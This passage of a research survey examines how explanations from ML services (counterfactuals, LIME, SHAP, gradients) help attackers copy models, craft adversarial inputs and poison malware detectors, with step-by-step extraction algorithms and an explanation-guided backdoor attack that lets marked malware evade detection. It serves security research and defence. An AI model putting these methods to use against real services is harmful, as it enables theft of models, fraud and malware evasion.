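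Wang and colleagues also had the service return counterfactuals that the target approved with more confidence, raising the required probability from 60% to 90%. This barely affected agreement. Neural networks tend to become overconfident during training, so the probability climbs steeply near the boundary, and a point with 90% probability may still be very close to it.

DualCF only works if the service also explains approvals. Few successful applicants ask how they could have been refused, and Wang and colleagues suggest offering counterfactuals in one direction only as a defence. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, found a way round this. Their attacker tells the copy that a counterfactual belongs at the boundary or beyond it, not firmly in the approved class. If the copy gives the counterfactual $w$ an approval probability of $\hat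 f(w)$, the penalty is

$$\begin{cases} \mathrm{CE}(\hat f(w), k) - h(k) & \text{if } \hat f(w) \le k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $k$ is usually 0.5, CE is cross-entropy (a standard measure of mismatch between probabilities), and subtracting $h(k)$ makes the penalty start from zero. The penalty applies when the copy classifies a counterfactual as rejected, but not when it classifies one as approved with high confidence. This matters because some counterfactuals lie well inside the approved region.

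With 400 queries and counterfactuals for refusals only, this raised agreement over Aïvodji and colleagues' method on all four datasets:

| Dataset | Counterfactuals as ordinary examples | Counterfactuals as boundary points |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 91% | 94% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 92% | 96% |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 91% | 96% |
| DCCC (credit card default) | 89% | 99% |

Both attackers had counterfactuals, so the gain comes from using them better and isn't marginal leakage.

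Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes*, tried to extract more information from fewer queries. Their attacker summarises each class as a small cloud of typical points, called a prototype, and assigns a new input to the class of the closer prototype. Each prototype is a compromise between the records in that class and the counterfactuals, which count as partial members of both classes. A penalty keeps the counterfactuals equally far from the two prototypes. The Wasserstein distance between two clouds measures how much mass has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other.

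With 300 queries, this method reached 93% or 94% agreement on the same four datasets, compared with 87% to 90% for Dissanayake and Dutta's method. However, the targets were logistic regression models, which have flat boundaries. A single exact nearest counterfactual would have revealed the whole boundary, so 93% agreement after 300 queries is a weak result. Dissanayake and Dutta's method may also have performed below its best. It reached 91% on the credit card data with 500 queries here, but 99% with 400 in their own test against a neural network.

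### How many counterfactuals does a curved boundary need?

The geometry of the loan example also applies to each small piece of a curved boundary. If a balloon expands from the refused applicant until it first touches the boundary, the contact point is the nearest counterfactual. The balloon and the boundary share a tangent plane there, and the line from the applicant to the counterfactual meets that plane at a right angle. Dissanayake and Dutta proved that this holds for any smooth boundary. Each nearest counterfactual therefore gives the attacker a point on the boundary and the boundary's slope at that point.

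If the approved region is convex, meaning that it has no dents, it lies entirely on one side of every such plane. The attacker can collect many planes and keep the region that lies on the approved side of all of them. The result is a polytope, a flat-sided shape that fits around the real region and gets tighter with each query. For $d$ features and a large number of queries $n$, the expected share of inputs that the copy gets wrong shrinks in proportion to

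$$n^{-2/(d-1)}$$

Doubling the number of queries cuts the error to a quarter when there are two features, but with ten features, halving the error takes about 23 times as many queries. The copies Dissanayake and Dutta trained improved faster than this on real data, so the formula seems to underestimate what an attacker can achieve.

Most neural networks don't have convex boundaries, but the boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces. For these networks, Dissanayake and Dutta divide the input space into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat inside each one. A single nearest counterfactual in a cell then reveals all of the boundary there. If the boundary passes through $k$ cells and the attacker chooses $n$ inputs at random, the chance of a complete copy is at least

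$$1 - k(1 - v)^n$$

where $v$ is the share of the input space whose counterfactuals land in the hardest cell to reach. Suppose there are 100 cells and each attracts counterfactuals from 0.5% of the space. The formula guarantees a 33% chance of success after 1,000 queries and 99.6% after 2,000. But an attacker doesn't know $k$ or $v$ in advance, and the number of cells can grow very quickly as features are added.

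The same analysis shows that a lender does little to protect a linear model by explaining only refusals, because the attacker just has to keep applying until the lender refuses once. With a more complicated model, losing the counterfactuals for approved applicants makes some parts of the boundary harder to reach.

### Copying a decision tree exactly

A decision tree asks a series of questions such as "is income above £30,000?", which cut the input space into boxes. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, introduced an attack that recovers all of these boxes. It assumes that the attacker can name any box and ask for the nearest point inside it that would get a different decision. The tree reconstruction attack then works as follows:

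1. The attacker starts a list of boxes to explore, with the whole input space as the only entry.
2. The attacker takes a box from the list and asks for the decision at its centre.
3. The attacker asks for the nearest counterfactual to the centre, within that box.
4. If there is none, the whole box gets the same decision, and the attacker records it as finished.
5. If there is one, the attacker looks at which features changed. Each new value marks a threshold in the tree, so the attacker cuts the box there and adds the pieces to the list.
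6. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 5 until the list is empty.

Suppose a decision tree has two features that run from 0 to 1, and approves when $u$ is above 0.6 and $v$ is above 0.3. The tree refuses the centre, (0.5, 0.5), and the nearest approval is at $u = 0.6$, so the attacker divides the square there. A second request shows that the left-hand box contains no approvals. In the right-hand box, the tree approves the centre, (0.8, 0.5), and the nearest refusal is at $v = 0.3$, so the attacker divides that box there. Two more requests confirm that each of the resulting boxes contains only one decision. The attacker now has an exact copy of the tree after five counterfactual requests.

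When the answer is "there is none," the attacker learns from one request that the decision doesn't change anywhere in the box, and so knows that the copy is exact. An attacker who sees only decisions could test a million points in the box and still miss a thin sliver where the decision changes.

The number of requests depends on how the thresholds are spread over the features. If feature $i$ has $s_i$ thresholds, Khouna and colleagues show that the worst case grows in proportion to the product of the $s_i$, leaving out features that the tree never uses. They also compare the attack with an ideal attacker who already knows the tree and only has to confirm it. This comparison, called a competitive ratio, is a standard way to judge algorithms that learn about a problem as they go. For a tree with $n$ thresholds in total, their formula simplifies to

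$$\frac{2\prod_i (s_i + 1) - 1}{2n + 1}$$

The thresholds divide the space into $\prod_i(s_i+1)$ boxes. If the decisions alternate like the squares of a chessboard, the attacker has to confirm every box and find enough cuts to separate them all, which gives the top line. The tree with two thresholds could have taken up to seven requests, against a minimum of five, for a ratio of 1.4. Twenty thresholds could take up to 6,249 requests if spread evenly over five features and 118,097 if spread over ten, against a minimum of 41 in both cases. Khouna and colleagues proved that no attack that works by repeatedly dividing the space can guarantee a better ratio.

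Trees trained on real data were much easier to copy than these worst cases. The attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an earlier exact method that requires the service to reveal which final box each input falls into. It also reached higher agreement than the methods of Aïvodji and colleagues and Wang and colleagues at any given number of queries.

The attack also made exact copies of random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. The number of requests it needed grew more slowly than the size of the forest, because large forests contain a lot of repetition. But the forest experiments used a version of the COMPAS data with only five features, three of which had two possible values. Forests with dozens of continuous features might be far harder to copy.

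### Exact bounds for linear models

Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, worked out how many queries are enough to recover a linear model with $p$ features. Their results cover logistic regression too. The answer depends mainly on how the service measures distance:

| What the service returns | Smooth distance, such as a straight line | Distance with corners, such as the sum of changes |
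|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | 1 counterfactual | $p+1$ counterfactuals |
| Robust counterfactual, with a known margin | 1 counterfactual and 1 decision | $p+1$ counterfactuals and $p+1$ decisions |

When distance is measured by adding up the changes to each feature, the points at a given distance from an applicant form a diamond rather than a circle. The boundary usually first touches the diamond at a corner, and boundaries with many different slopes can touch the same corner. Only one feature changes at a corner, as in the advice from the loan example. The attacker uses the first counterfactual to learn which way the service moves applicants, then chooses $p$ more applicants whose counterfactuals will all be different.

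Otto and colleagues conclude that distances with corners protect a model better. The distance Wachter and colleagues recommend has corners, so a lender who followed their advice would already have this protection. But with ten features, an attacker needs 11 counterfactuals instead of one, which would stop few people.

They also conclude that robust counterfactuals, which include a safety margin like the one that led to (3.8, 3.4), add protection because the attacker needs more queries. However, the extra queries are needed only to learn the decision on each starting point, which a service would normally give along with the counterfactual. A service that explains only refusals reveals the decision by whether it gives an explanation. The attacker's main difficulty would be not knowing the margin, a case these bounds don't cover.

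### Do real services meet these conditions?

The exact attacks assume that the service always finds the nearest counterfactual. Otto and colleagues acknowledge that services often use approximate searches, and that the paper's bounds may not apply to features with fixed categories or to those an applicant can't change. Rounding can also make the calculation inaccurate. If the lender rounded (3.2, 2.6) to (3, 3), the direction from (2, 1) would become (1, 2). The attacker would conclude that $v$ counts twice as much as $u$, when it counts only a third more. Starting from an applicant much farther from the boundary would reduce the error.

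Practical tools can miss the smallest change by much more than this. Aïvodji and colleagues give the example of a 33-year-old whose income the model puts below $50,000. One of DiCE's suggestions for changing the prediction is to get a doctorate, make $33,703 in capital gains and work one hour less a week. A smaller change would probably have worked.

An attacker can train an accurate copy of a model even when the counterfactuals are not the nearest possible ones. Dissanayake and Dutta compared six ways of generating counterfactuals on the HELOC dataset, using 200 queries. With the nearest counterfactuals, the copy agreed with the original model 96% of the time. Agreement was 95% or 96% with sparse changes, changes limited to certain features, real past records and robust counterfactuals. Past records worked this well even though each one reveals little about the boundary by itself. Only C-CHVAE,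 which uses a neural network to generate realistic applicants, reduced agreement substantially, to 82%.

When Khouna and colleagues ran the two older attacks against trees, both did better with DiCE's approximate counterfactuals than with exact ones. They suggest this was because DiCE's counterfactuals were more varied and didn't all lie next to the boundary. Switching to approximate counterfactuals would therefore block the attacks that need exact ones, but it might not make the model hard to copy.

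The tree reconstruction attack requires the most from a service. The attacker must be able to limit the search for counterfactuals to a box, meaning a chosen range for each feature. Some tools partly allow this by letting people rule out changes they can't make. But the service must also be certain when no counterfactual exists, and an approximate search that finds nothing might have missed one. Khouna and colleagues used an exact solver, so such a service is possible, but an operator would have to choose to offer it.

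Attackers also need to be able to send whatever queries they like. This is realistic on a cloud platform that charges for each prediction. An attacker would have trouble collecting 1,000 refusals from a bank, because a lender may ask for proof of income and, as Dissanayake and Dutta point out, applying for a credit card can lower the applicant's credit score. None of the experiments here attacked a live commercial service. The researchers trained the target models and ran the counterfactual generators themselves.

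Limits on each customer's queries help less if customers share their results. Every exact counterfactual also shows that no closer point would have changed the decision. If the nearest approval to (2, 1) is two units away, the lender must refuse everyone less than two units from (2, 1). Otto and colleagues show how to combine such facts from any collection of counterfactuals, including ones the attacker didn't choose, to work out which other applicants a linear model would approve or refuse. A group of refused applicants could therefore map part of a lender's boundary by comparing their letters, without sending any extra queries.

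## Do LIME and SHAP explanations tell an attacker anything they could not work out alone?

LIME and SHAP usually return only a list of features with a score for each, which is less information than a gradient or a counterfactual gives. In *AUTOLYCUS*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023) showed how an attacker could use such a list to choose the next query. They picked these two methods because the major cloud platforms use them. They also note that the platforms build most of their explanation tools for model developers, not for customers who query a finished model.

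### How AUTOLYCUS chooses its queries

One of the targets is a decision tree that recommends a crop from measurements of soil and weather. The attacker submits a record for a field with a humidity of 91.71, and the tree recommends oranges. LIME ranks humidity, potassium and phosphorus as the three most important features and gives a range for each. The range for humidity starts at 88.50. The attacker copies the record, changes the humidity to 88.49, just outside the range, and submits the altered record.

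The whole attack repeats this step:

1. The attacker sends a sample and receives a decision and an explanation.
2. For each of the top three features, the attacker makes new samples in which only that feature changes, to a value just outside its range.
3. The attacker discards impossible values and duplicates, and puts the remaining samples in a queue.
4. The attacker sends the next sample in the queue, and continues until the query budget runs out.
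5. The attacker trains a copy on all the samples and the target's decisions.

SHAP returns no ranges, so the attacker moves each top feature by a fixed step. With a step of 10, a potassium level of 9 becomes 19, because subtracting 10 would give an impossible level of −1. The attacker also limits how many samples each class can contribute, so that one common crop doesn't use up the budget.

The attacker needs a few real samples to start from. The experiments used one per class with LIME and five with SHAP. The attacker also knows the target's model type and the values each feature can take.

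### What AUTOLYCUS achieved

Oksuz and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets, covering iris flowers, crops, breast tumours, census incomes, nursery-school applications and mushrooms. The main targets were decision trees, random forests, logistic regression, naive Bayes (which treats each feature as separate evidence) and k-nearest neighbours (which follows the most similar past cases). No attack in the main comparison used more than 1,000 queries:

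| Target | AUTOLYCUS queries | Agreement | Queries an earlier attack needed for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, decision tree | 10 | 100% | 246 |
| Iris, logistic regression | 100 | 100% | 644 |
| Breast cancer, logistic regression | 100 | 99.2% | not reported |
| Adult income, logistic regression | 1,000 | 99.8% | 1,485 |
| Adult income, decision tree | 1,000 | 93.7% | 18,323 |

The last two columns aren't directly comparable, because the earlier attacks continued until the copy was exact. Their totals don't show how good a copy they would have had after 1,000 queries. For the breast cancer dataset, Oksuz and colleagues guessed that the earlier attack would need at least 644 queries and claimed a 6.4-fold reduction. In their later survey, they accept that nobody can establish a ratio for that dataset.

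The table also can't show how much the explanations helped, because AUTOLYCUS differs from the earlier attacks in several other ways. The paper's only simple baseline was a copy trained on the starting samples without any queries. On the breast cancer dataset, ten starting samples were enough to make this copy fairly accurate.

The attack failed on images when the explanations scored single pixels. One pixel means very little by itself, and the scores were about equal, so the attacker had no useful ranking to follow. Results on small neural networks were mixed. Copies of a breast cancer network reached up to 100% agreement with the original after 100 queries, but extra queries did little to improve copies of a mushroom network made using LIME explanations.

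The attack may not have depended on secret information in LIME's ranges, since the copies improved when the researchers added moderate random noise to the ranges as a defence. The noise improved the copies by making the queries more varied.

### Where LIME's ranges come from

According to its documentation, LIME by default divides each continuous feature into quartiles, four bins that each hold a quarter of the data. These bins are the ranges that appear in the explanation, and LIME takes their edges from a table of background data that the operator supplies. It then fits a linear approximation to the model's outputs for artificial applicants, using only whether each of their features falls in the same bin as the real applicant's.

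Suppose the lender from the earlier examples supplies its customer records, in which a quarter of customers earn less than £24,000, half less than £33,000 and three quarters less than £47,000. An applicant earning £30,000 receives an explanation with the entry "income between £24,000 and £33,000" and a negative score. AUTOLYCUS would next try incomes just below £24,000 and just above £33,000.

An attacker who has never seen an explanation can choose almost the same queries. Suppose the attacker knows the incomes of eight people similar to the lender's customers: £18,000, £22,000, £27,000, £31,000, £36,000, £44,000, £52,000 and £75,000. If the attacker divides the list into four pairs and places an edge halfway between each pair and the next, the edges are £24,500, £33,500 and £48,000. The attacker's two queries for the £30,000 applicant would each be £500 away from the ones that LIME's output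 suggests.

These edges depend on the customers' data, not on where the lender's decision flips, although Oksuz and colleagues call them decision boundaries. An applicant with £10,000 of debt needs an income of £45,000 for approval. If the lender raised that figure to £90,000, LIME would return the same edges, because the customers' incomes would be the same. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, add that this background data need not be the data that trained the model.

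### Testing the ranking and the bin edges separately

*Cutpurse*, by a group at the University of Tübingen, analysed AUTOLYCUS to find out which parts of the explanation mattered. The group kept five of the datasets, replaced the Iris dataset with handwritten digits, and attacked the same five model families, which gave 30 targets. For the main tests, they split the data in ten different ways and retrained each target for each split.

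The researchers tested the ranking by comparing it with an attack that changed three random features instead of the three that the explanation ranked highest. Following SHAP's ranking changed agreement by −0.16 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −1.77 to +1.35. For LIME the average change was −0.64 points, and the interval again included zero. The effect varied a lot between targets. On the mushroom data, SHAP's ranking raised agreement by 9.8 points for a decision tree but lowered it by 11.2 points for logistic regression. The researchers found no rule that predicted on which targets the ranking would help.

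The ranking may fail to help because an attacker who follows it keeps changing the same few features. A copy also has to match how the target treats the less important features, and an attacker who chooses at random eventually changes them all. AUTOLYCUS's own tests on the adult income data suggest this. The copy's agreement with a logistic regression target never passed 77% when the attack changed only the top feature, but it reached 95% when the attack could change the top five.

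The bin edges made a much bigger difference. The group compared moving a feature just past the edge of its bin with moving it one unit from its current value. Using the edges raised agreement by 6.66 points on average, and by 40.9 points for logistic regression on the crop data. The large gains came on datasets where most or all features are continuous. Edges mean little for a category such as the colour of a mushroom, because the software must first number the colours in an arbitrary order.

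Part of the 40.9 points probably reflects how poor the alternative was. A field in the crop data might have a rainfall of 101, and changing that to 102 will rarely alter the recommendation. Moving the value to the edge of a bin changes the query much more.

The group then tested whether the edges had to come from the service. For the 12 targets on which edges had clearly helped, they instead gave the attacker edges calculated from a separate tenth of the data. These did better than the service's edges by 0.71 points on average, too small a difference to matter. On the crop data with logistic regression, edges calculated from a single example of each crop added 40.7 points, compared with 40.9 for the service's edges.

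The attacker needed more data for the digits. With logistic regression, the service's edges added 18.6 points, while the attacker's added 12.9 from one example per digit and 20.1 from the full tenth. The attacker also did worse when it had no examples of many classes. With examples of only six of the 17 crops, or four of the ten digits, its edges were worse than the service's by 5.4 points on average, but they still added 20.4 points compared with using no edges.

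LIME can also place its edges using labels, by fitting a small decision tree to each feature. The attacker can imitate this with the target's decisions on the starting samples as the labels. With two samples per class, the results were within about four points, in either direction, of those obtained with the service's edges.

### An attack that needs no explanations

The group used these findings to build an attack of its own, also called CUTPURSE. The attacker calculates quartile edges from their own data before starting, then works in three phases:

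1. **Spread out.** The attacker makes up to 15 new samples by mixing the features of existing ones or altering a few values. The attacker picks samples that differ from those already collected but still look plausible, and keeps exploring from those that the target classifies with more than 80% confidence.
2. **Find the boundary.** The attacker takes up to ten pairs of starting samples that received different decisions. For each pair, the attacker builds a sample between them and repeatedly halves the distance to one of the pair, keeping the half where the decision seems to change. Eight halvings produce eight training examples, most of them near the boundary.
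3. **Explore from the edges.** The attacker changes random features to values just outside their bins, as AUTOLYCUS does with its top-ranked features, until the budget runs out.

The group compared five attacks with the same budget and starting samples:

| Attack | Average agreement, 30 targets | Crop data, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Random features, no edges | 68.8% | 38.9% |
| AUTOLYCUS with bin edges withheld | 69.6% | 39.5% |
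| AUTOLYCUS with the service's edges | 76.3% | 80.4% |
| Random features, attacker's own edges | 76.8% | 82.3% |
| CUTPURSE | 80.1% | 91.6% |

On the four datasets with continuous features, CUTPURSE beat AUTOLYCUS by 16.3 points when the service withheld its bin edges and by about 7 points when it returned them. Withholding the edges would therefore stop an attacker who ran AUTOLYCUS exactly as published, but would do little to stop one who had a small sample of suitable data.

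Most of the 16.3 points came from replacing the missing edges. An attack with random features and its own edges was already 10.5 points ahead, and the first two phases added another 5.9. CUTPURSE's 7-point lead over the full AUTOLYCUS partly depends on step size. When both attacks used the same rule for setting step size, the lead was 4.0 points with one rule and 5.5 with the other.

CUTPURSE did worse than AUTOLYCUS on the two datasets with only categorical features, by 2.5 points on average. It could also do worse when the attacker had only 100 queries, because its first two phases used more than half of them.

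The crop result in the table, 80.4% agreement, is well below the figure of close to 100% that Oksuz and colleagues originally reported for AUTOLYCUS with LIME on the same kind of target. According to *Cutpurse*, the two results were scored differently. Oksuz and colleagues trained several copies and reported the one that best matched the target on the test data, while the Tübingen group reported the average across its copies.

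### What a fair comparison has to include

On the crop data, agreement for AUTOLYCUS falls from 80.4% to 39.5% when the service withholds its bin edges and the attack uses one-unit steps instead. This comparison meets the usual definition of marginal leakage, since it changes only the edges, but it is misleading because the attacker already had the data to replace them and AUTOLYCUS didn't use it. Someone who tested only AUTOLYCUS would probably conclude that the edges had revealed a great deal about the model.

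To find out whether explanations help an attacker, an operator needs to compare the best attack that uses them with the best attack that doesn't. Running one published attack with the explanations switched off isn't enough, because a real attacker would adapt to not having them. Oksuz and colleagues make a related point about membership inference, where an attack without explanations also improved substantially on older attacks.

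The conclusion about bin edges depends on what the attacker has. CUTPURSE assumes the attacker has a few realistic samples, ideally from every class, and a copy from the same family of models as the target. It also assumes that the service returns probabilities, which makes some of these targets easy to copy even without explanations. For example, the crop model has seven features, so if it is a logistic regression that returns exact probabilities, an attacker could solve for all its weights with eight well-chosen queries.

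The Tübingen group doesn't extend the result to neural networks, data with very many features or attackers with no data. The result also doesn't apply to gradients, which give the direction in which to move an input, or to counterfactuals, which the attacker can't calculate from background data alone.

Even for LIME and SHAP, the experiments tested the scores only as a way to choose which features to change, but the scores contain more than a ranking of features. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for a linear model, LIME's scores are proportional to the model's weights. In the simplest case, a feature's score is the model's average output when the feature's value is in the same bin as in the input being explained, minus the average output when it is in another bin.

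Suppose the lender's artificial applicants earn an average of £29,000 in the applicant's income bin and £43,000 in the other three. The lender's rule adds two points for each £1,000, so LIME gives income a score of 2 × (29 − 43) = −28. An attacker who knew both averages could divide −28 by −14 and recover the weight of 2. An attacker who had only the eight incomes from the earlier example would estimate the weight at about 2.3. Attackers can recover a linear model's weights from SHAP scores in a similar way, as the first loan example showed.

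An attacker could also calculate these scores alone, with LIME or with Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that Lundberg and Lee designed to work with any model. But a single LIME explanation would take 5,000 queries by default, five times the largest query budget in these experiments. *Cutpurse* did not count explanations from the service toward that budget, and the ranking still did not help the attacker. An attack that used the scores themselves might gain much more from such explanations.

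## Do explanations make it easier to fool a classifier?

To make a model get one input wrong, an attacker only needs to know which small changes to that input will shift the decision, not how the whole model works. The gradient at that input contains this information. If brightening a certain pixel lowers the score for "dog", an attacker who wants the model to miss the dog brightens that pixel. A service that returns only a label or a probability doesn't reveal the gradient, so the attacker has to estimate it.

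### Estimating a gradient from queries

*Prior Convictions* (2018) points out that changing one input value at a time, as in the attacks that copy a network without released gradients, takes far too many queries for a large image. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) gives the number as 536,406 for a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, two for every colour value of every pixel. Those queries estimate only one gradient, and the attacker needs a new one after each step.

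Attackers can save queries by changing all the inputs at once in a random direction. Suppose a model has two inputs and a gradient of (3, 1), which the attacker doesn't know. The attacker moves slightly in the direction (1, 1) and finds that the output rises at a rate of 4. Multiplying the direction by this rate gives a first guess of (4, 4). In the direction (1, −1) the rate is 2, so the second guess is (2, −2). The average of the two guesses is (3, 1), the true gradient.

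With $B$ random directions $u_b$ and a small step $\delta$, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\delta B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(f(x+\delta u_b) - f(x-\delta u_b)\big)\,u_b$$

Each direction is a probe that costs two queries. Two probes were enough in the example because there were only two inputs and the directions were at right angles. In an image, a random direction has almost nothing to do with the gradient, so each guess is nearly all noise. Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, give the total variance of the estimate as

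$$\frac{n+1}{B}\,\|g\|^2$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $g$ is the true gradient. With 10,000 inputs, the attacker needs about 10,000 probes before the typical error is as small as the gradient itself. Attackers often make do with much rougher estimates, but then each step achieves less.

### How an explanation narrows the search

Quan and colleagues let the attacker tilt every probe towards the explanation $e$ that the service returns:

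$$u_b = \sqrt{\lambda}\,u + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,e$$

Here $u$ is a random direction and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker relies on chance. If $\lambda$ is 1, the attacker ignores the explanation, and if it is 0, every probe goes in the explanation's direction, so the variance is zero.

The estimate may now be wrong in a different way, because the explanation may not point along the gradient. The squared error this causes, called the bias, is

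$$(1-\lambda)^2\,\|g\|^2\,(1-\cos^2\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the explanation and the gradient. An explanation that is the gradient has a cosine of 1 and causes no bias.

Even a mediocre explanation can save an attacker many queries. If a classifier has 10,000 input features, an attacker needs about 3,300 random probes to estimate the gradient with a cosine of 0.5 to the true one. An explanation with the same cosine provides an equally good direction immediately. However, the attacker can keep improving the random estimate by adding probes, while the explanation alone stays at 0.5.

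Quan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.9 in their experiments. At that setting, the variance in their derivation falls by less than a fifth, which can't account for the large savings they measured. For an ordinary photograph, the derivation takes the random part of a probe to be hundreds of times longer than the explanation. If the two parts start out at similar lengths, a small weight on a good explanation has a much bigger effect.

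### A tenfold cut in queries

Quan and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used up to 100 images that the model had classified correctly, and compared each attack with one that used only the model's outputs. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's decision and kept the total change to the image below a limit.

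They tried two kinds of service. One returned probabilities, and the attacker could aim for any wrong answer. The other returned only the top label, and the attacker had to reach a chosen class but could change the image up to ten times as much. These are the success rates when the attacker tilted the probes towards the explanation:

| Explanation returned | Probabilities, 1,000 queries | Probabilities, 8,000 queries | Label only, 1,000 queries | Label only, 4,000 queries |
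|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 20.0% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Gradient | 76.7% | 83.3% | 61.0% | 98.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 26.7% | 26.7% | 68.8% | 96.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 23.3% | 23.3% | 23.8% | 57.6% |

Quan and colleagues estimate that all three explanations cut the number of queries needed for a given success rate by a factor of about ten. In the probability setting, though, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped only at the start. Their success rates didn't rise between 1,000 and 8,000 queries, as the bias formula predicts for explanations that differ from the gradient. By 8,000 queries, the attacker with no explanation had almost caught up.

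The label-only results matter most to operators who hide probabilities to slow attackers down. Without an explanation, hiding them works well, and only 5.1% of attacks succeed after 4,000 queries. Returning the gradient as an explanation removes nearly all of this protection.

An attacker without explanations might beat this baseline by using gradients from other models. Quan and colleagues tested an existing attack of this kind, QEBA, which uses five other image classifiers. In the label-only setting, it succeeded 6.8% of the time after 4,000 queries and 39.0% after 8,000, so the released gradient was still far more useful.

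The tenfold figure may be too low for raw gradients, because an attacker who knew that the explanation was the exact gradient could follow it instead of sending random probes.

Explanations that look less like gradients were harder to exploit. Guided Backprop, for example, changes the gradient to produce a cleaner picture. Biasing probes towards Guided Backprop or Grad-CAM maps made the attack less effective than using no explanation. An attacker could still benefit by training a copy of the classifier to reproduce the explanations and using the copy's gradients, which cut queries by a factor of two or three when the service returned probabilities. With SmoothGrad explanations, this method raised the success rate after 1,000 queries from 26.7% to 60.0%.

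A saliency map without signs shows where the model is sensitive but not whether to make a pixel brighter or darker. An attacker can still use it to make larger random changes in those regions and smaller ones elsewhere. For the three gradient-like methods, this reduced the number of queries by a factor of three to five when the classifier returned probabilities and by a factor of about two when it returned only labels. LIME maps used in the same way gave little advantage.

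Quan and colleagues ran these tests on a standard research model, not a live service. A live service might show its saliency map only as a small, coloured picture, which would give the attacker a less precise direction than the underlying numbers would.

### When a counterfactual is also an adversarial example

A counterfactual gives an attacker more than a gradient does, because it is a finished input that the model classifies differently. Wachter and colleagues noticed that the methods for finding counterfactuals and adversarial examples solve the same problem. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) shows when those methods give the same answer.

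For a linear model with weights $w$, both Wachter and colleagues' method and DeepFool, a well-known attack on image classifiers, can produce the change

$$\frac{s - f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

where $f(x)$ is the current score and $s$ is the score needed. In the earlier loan example, the weights were (3, 4), the applicant scored 10 and approval required 20. The formula gives 10/25 × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6), which takes the applicant from (2, 1) to (3.2, 2.6), exactly the counterfactual that the lender returned. An attacker running DeepFool would have produced the same application.

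Neural networks are roughly linear over short distances, so the two methods should also agree near the decision boundary. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this with logistic regression and neural networks on the Adult income data and the COMPAS reoffending data. For each method, they ranked the features by how much the method changed them, then measured how closely the rankings matched, with 1 meaning identical. Similar methods scored between 0.90 and 1.00. When they paired a gradient-based method with one that searches only for realistic records, most scores were between 0.63 and 0.86.

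The experiments allowed every method to change every feature, which makes their results more alike than they would be in practice. A lender would normally rule out advice to become younger or change sex, whereas an attacker would avoid changing the features that the lender checks.

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) illustrates this with a loan applicant whom a bank's model has refused. A counterfactual might be that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer outstanding loan. An adversarial example might be an application that lists two more pets than the applicant owns. The bank is unlikely to ask for proof of the pets, and owning more pets doesn't make the applicant more likely to repay.

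Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples differ in kind. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that they are formally equivalent and differ in whether people can make sense of the features that changed. A person can understand "earn €5,000 more" as a reason, but not a list of altered pixel values. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) instead emphasises their different aims. Attackers on image classifiers want changes that nobody will notice, which often conflicts with the counterfactual aim of changing only a few features.

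Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals differ from adversarial examples because only adversarial examples have to make the model wrong. A digit classifier that never made a mistake would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, since for any picture of a 3 there is a most similar picture that really shows a 9.

A smaller difference is how close the altered input must be to the original. An attacker can make a larger change than necessary, and may prefer to because it is more likely to fool other models too. A counterfactual should be as close as possible, or it may include irrelevant changes. For example, if the suggested record also changed the applicant's gender, the applicant might wrongly conclude that gender had affected the decision.

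Freiesleben also explains why the same search tends to produce sensible advice for loans and adversarial examples for images. Training images cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so the nearest input with a different label is probably unlike anything in the training data, and the model is unreliable on such inputs. A loan model has far fewer features, and methods that change only a few of them usually produce a record that could belong to a real person.

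The danger of a counterfactual depends on whether someone can change the input without changing the facts behind it. Advice to earn more is harmless if the lender checks payslips, but if the lender doesn't, a fraudster can learn from it what to claim. An exact rule can be just as useful to a fraudster. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) point out in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* that if an explanation for a refusal cites a value of $5,000 or less, an attacker can try $5,001.

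### Malware and intrusion detectors

Malware writers are unusually well placed to make changes meant to fool a classifier, because they can alter a file without altering what it does. But they are more constrained than someone attacking an image classifier, since a careless change may stop the program from running.

In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) studied backdoor poisoning, an attack that begins before the detector is trained. Security companies train detectors on files that the public submits to shared collections. An attacker can submit harmless files that all have the same unusual combination of feature values, and the detector learns to associate that combination with harmless software. The attacker later adds the same combination to malware. The attacker never has to falsify a label, because the submitted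 files really are harmless.

The attacker uses SHAP to choose the mark. SHAP scores show how strongly each feature pushes a file towards "malware" or "harmless", so adding them up over many files shows which features influence the detector most. The attacker then builds the mark from those features, using values that already occur in harmless files.

The main tests used EMBER, a public dataset that describes Windows programs by 2,351 features. Severi and colleagues poisoned 6,000 files, or 1% of the training data, with a mark of eight features. When malware that a clean detector had always caught carried the mark, the poisoned detector caught less than 3% of it. Its accuracy on ordinary files hardly changed, so the company would have had little reason to suspect anything.

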